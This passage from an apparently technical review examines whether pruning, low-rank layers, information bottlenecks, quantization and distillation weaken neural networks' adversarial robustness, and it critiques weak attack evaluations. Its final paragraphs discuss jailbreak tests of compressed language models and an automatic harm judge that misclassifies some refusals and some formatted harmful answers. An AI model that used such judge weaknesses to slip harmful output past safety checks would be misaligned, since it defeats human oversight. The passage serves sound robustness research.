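| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

Removing 90% of the network's parameters lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, which suggests that a robust network doesn't need most of them. Even when 99% were removed, clean accuracy fell nearly as much as robust accuracy, so the network mostly became worse at the task rather than easier to attack. The last column suggests that the extra parameters matter more during training than afterwards. A sparse network can be robust, but it is hard to train one without starting from a larger network.

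Two other results show larger losses from pruning. Removing half of the VGG16's filters deletes only about three quarters of the connections in most layers, but it lowered robust accuracy from 51% to 38.0%, a bigger loss than removing 99% of the connections individually. Pruning also did more harm on ImageNet, a harder task that leaves a network with less spare capacity. The robust accuracy of a ResNet50 that kept 5% of its connections fell from 32.0% to 21.4%.

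In another experiment, Sehwag and colleagues started with an ordinary network that had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They removed half of its connections, left the remaining weights unchanged, and robust accuracy rose to 43.5%. Sparsity alone did not produce this robustness, because they used attacked images to choose which connections to keep, which is itself a form of adversarial training with an enormous number of possible choices. But deletion was the only change to the network, so here making it smaller removed whatever made it fragile. This conflicts with the third premise, which assumes that efficient networks discard what would protect them.

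### Low rank that follows the data

Other researchers have used low rank as a defence, although the results on compressibility suggest that low-rank layers are dangerous. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses low-rank representations of the images, not low-rank trained weights. Natural images vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so a classifier can ignore the other directions with little loss, which prevents an attacker from using them. This is the harmless case in the earlier example, where the image lies in the directions that the matrix keeps.

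Awasthi's team used such representations to improve on the l2 guarantees of randomized smoothing for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This might work because the representation removes most of the noise that smoothing adds. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each of 3,072 dimensions has a typical length of 13.9, but if the classifier keeps only 200 dimensions, the noise that reaches it has a typical length of 3.5. The network can then classify more of the noisy copies correctly, which increases the guaranteed distance. Because the guarantee is proved mathematically, gradient masking cannot inflate it.

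Low rank helps less reliably against l-infinity changes, because the benefit depends on which directions remain. An attack that brightens every value by 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74. A representation that keeps only overall brightness retains the whole attack, whereas one that keeps a single pixel value retains a length of only 0.03. The l-infinity guarantee from Awasthi and colleagues uses the largest l2 length that a permitted change can have, but it covers changes measured in the new representation, not in pixels.

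*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) applied the idea inside a ResNet18 by encouraging low-rank activations during training on clean images. Its tests on CIFAR-10 included PGD attacks on the low-rank network. Because the low-rank structure might mask gradients, they also included attacks built on an ordinary network. Those attacks are a sensible check, but they can miss weaknesses that only the low-rank network has. An attack designed for the low-rank network would be a stricter test.

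Rank alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network is robust. Stevinson and colleagues make a similar point about the final layer, where two sets of class directions can have the same rank but overlap differently, which gives them different weaknesses. A low-rank representation can protect a classifier if it keeps the directions in which the classes differ most, but a penalty on the weights doesn't ensure that those directions are kept.

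### Limits on information about the input

An information bottleneck puts pressure on the cues themselves more directly than pruning does. If X is the input, Y the label and Z the network's representation, training minimises

−I(Z; Y) + β · I(Z; X),

where I is mutual information and β here sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards the network for keeping information about the label, and the second penalises it for keeping information about the input. If the third premise is right, this should make networks more fragile, because any cue that repeats what another cue says about the label adds cost without benefit.

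The first results suggested that pressure for efficiency improves robustness. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained networks with the conditional entropy bottleneck, a version of the information bottleneck that in practice adds noise to the last hidden layer and pulls each image's representation towards the average for its class. Without adversarial training, many of their CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate under a 20-step PGD attack than an adversarially trained network, and stronger compression penalties generally made them more robust. Their accuracy on clean images was about 94% or higher, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network.

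Alemi later helped correct this picture in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021). The researchers noticed that under the same kind of attack, even some undefended networks scored higher than the adversarially trained one, which could only mean that the attack was failing. With stronger attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for the undefended networks and 15.8% for the best bottleneck network. The scores varied widely between random seeds. On handwritten digits, restarting the attack from more random points was enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Some bottleneck networks may still be a little more robust than undefended ones, but their earlier advantage over adversarial training came mostly from masked gradients.

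Korshunova and colleagues also built a small example that shows why the penalty might not help. Each input has two numbers. The sign of the first always gives the correct class, and its size can be anything up to 10. The sign of the second gives the correct class 90% of the time, and its size is never more than 1. The ideal representation keeps one bit, the sign of the first number, but the trained bottleneck classifier used both numbers, so an attack could fool it by shifting only the second number, by 1.

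Even a perfect bottleneck wouldn't reliably make a network use the more robust cue. In the line images of Fawzi and colleagues, the robust cue (the line's direction) and the fragile one (overall brightness) each take one bit, so the penalty is the same for both. Information measures how many distinctions a network makes, regardless of how far an attacker must move an image to change them. These experiments therefore don't confirm the third premise, but they also give little support to the opposite idea, that compression makes networks robust.

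### Quantized and distilled models

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.2% of the range. This leaves the singular values almost unchanged and removes no units or connections. As one would expect, it reduces robustness only slightly. Sehwag and colleagues found that quantizing their pruned networks to 8 bits lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a point each, even in networks that had already lost 99% of their connections. Barsbey and colleagues suggest combining moderate pruning or low rank with quantization or distillation, but they did not test this.

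Companies compress language models far more often than small image classifiers, but the evidence on language models is harder to interpret. Researchers can't limit changes to a prompt to 8/255, as they can with pixels, so they have to decide which changes preserve its meaning. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested language models that write code. One of its attacks translates a request into German and back, which in one case replaced "given" with "specified". Contrary to the researchers' expectations, quantization made the models more robust to such changes. However, translation does not search for the most damaging wording, so the test is closer to adding random noise than to a worst-case attack.

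Other studies use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it has learned to refuse. These studies test whether compression preserves the refusals, and they let the attacker rewrite the whole prompt. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attacks compressed models that reason at length before they answer, and its attacks use only the models' visible outputs. This is realistic for models offered as online services, but it excludes gradient-based attacks, which would be the natural way to look for the sensitive directions that Barsbey and colleagues describe.

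*UniComp* (2026) compares pruning, quantization and distillation in language models, and finds that compression tends to preserve factual knowledge better than other abilities. It also tests the models with jailbreaks, but the automatic judge that decides whether an answer is harmful agreed with human labels only 61.5% of the time. The judge marked one compressed model's answer as harmful when the model had refused a request for harmful pranks written with digits in place of letters. It also marked some harmful answers as safe when they lacked punctuation or were formatted as structured data. If compression changes how a model writes, such a judge could report a change in safety where there is none, or miss a real one.
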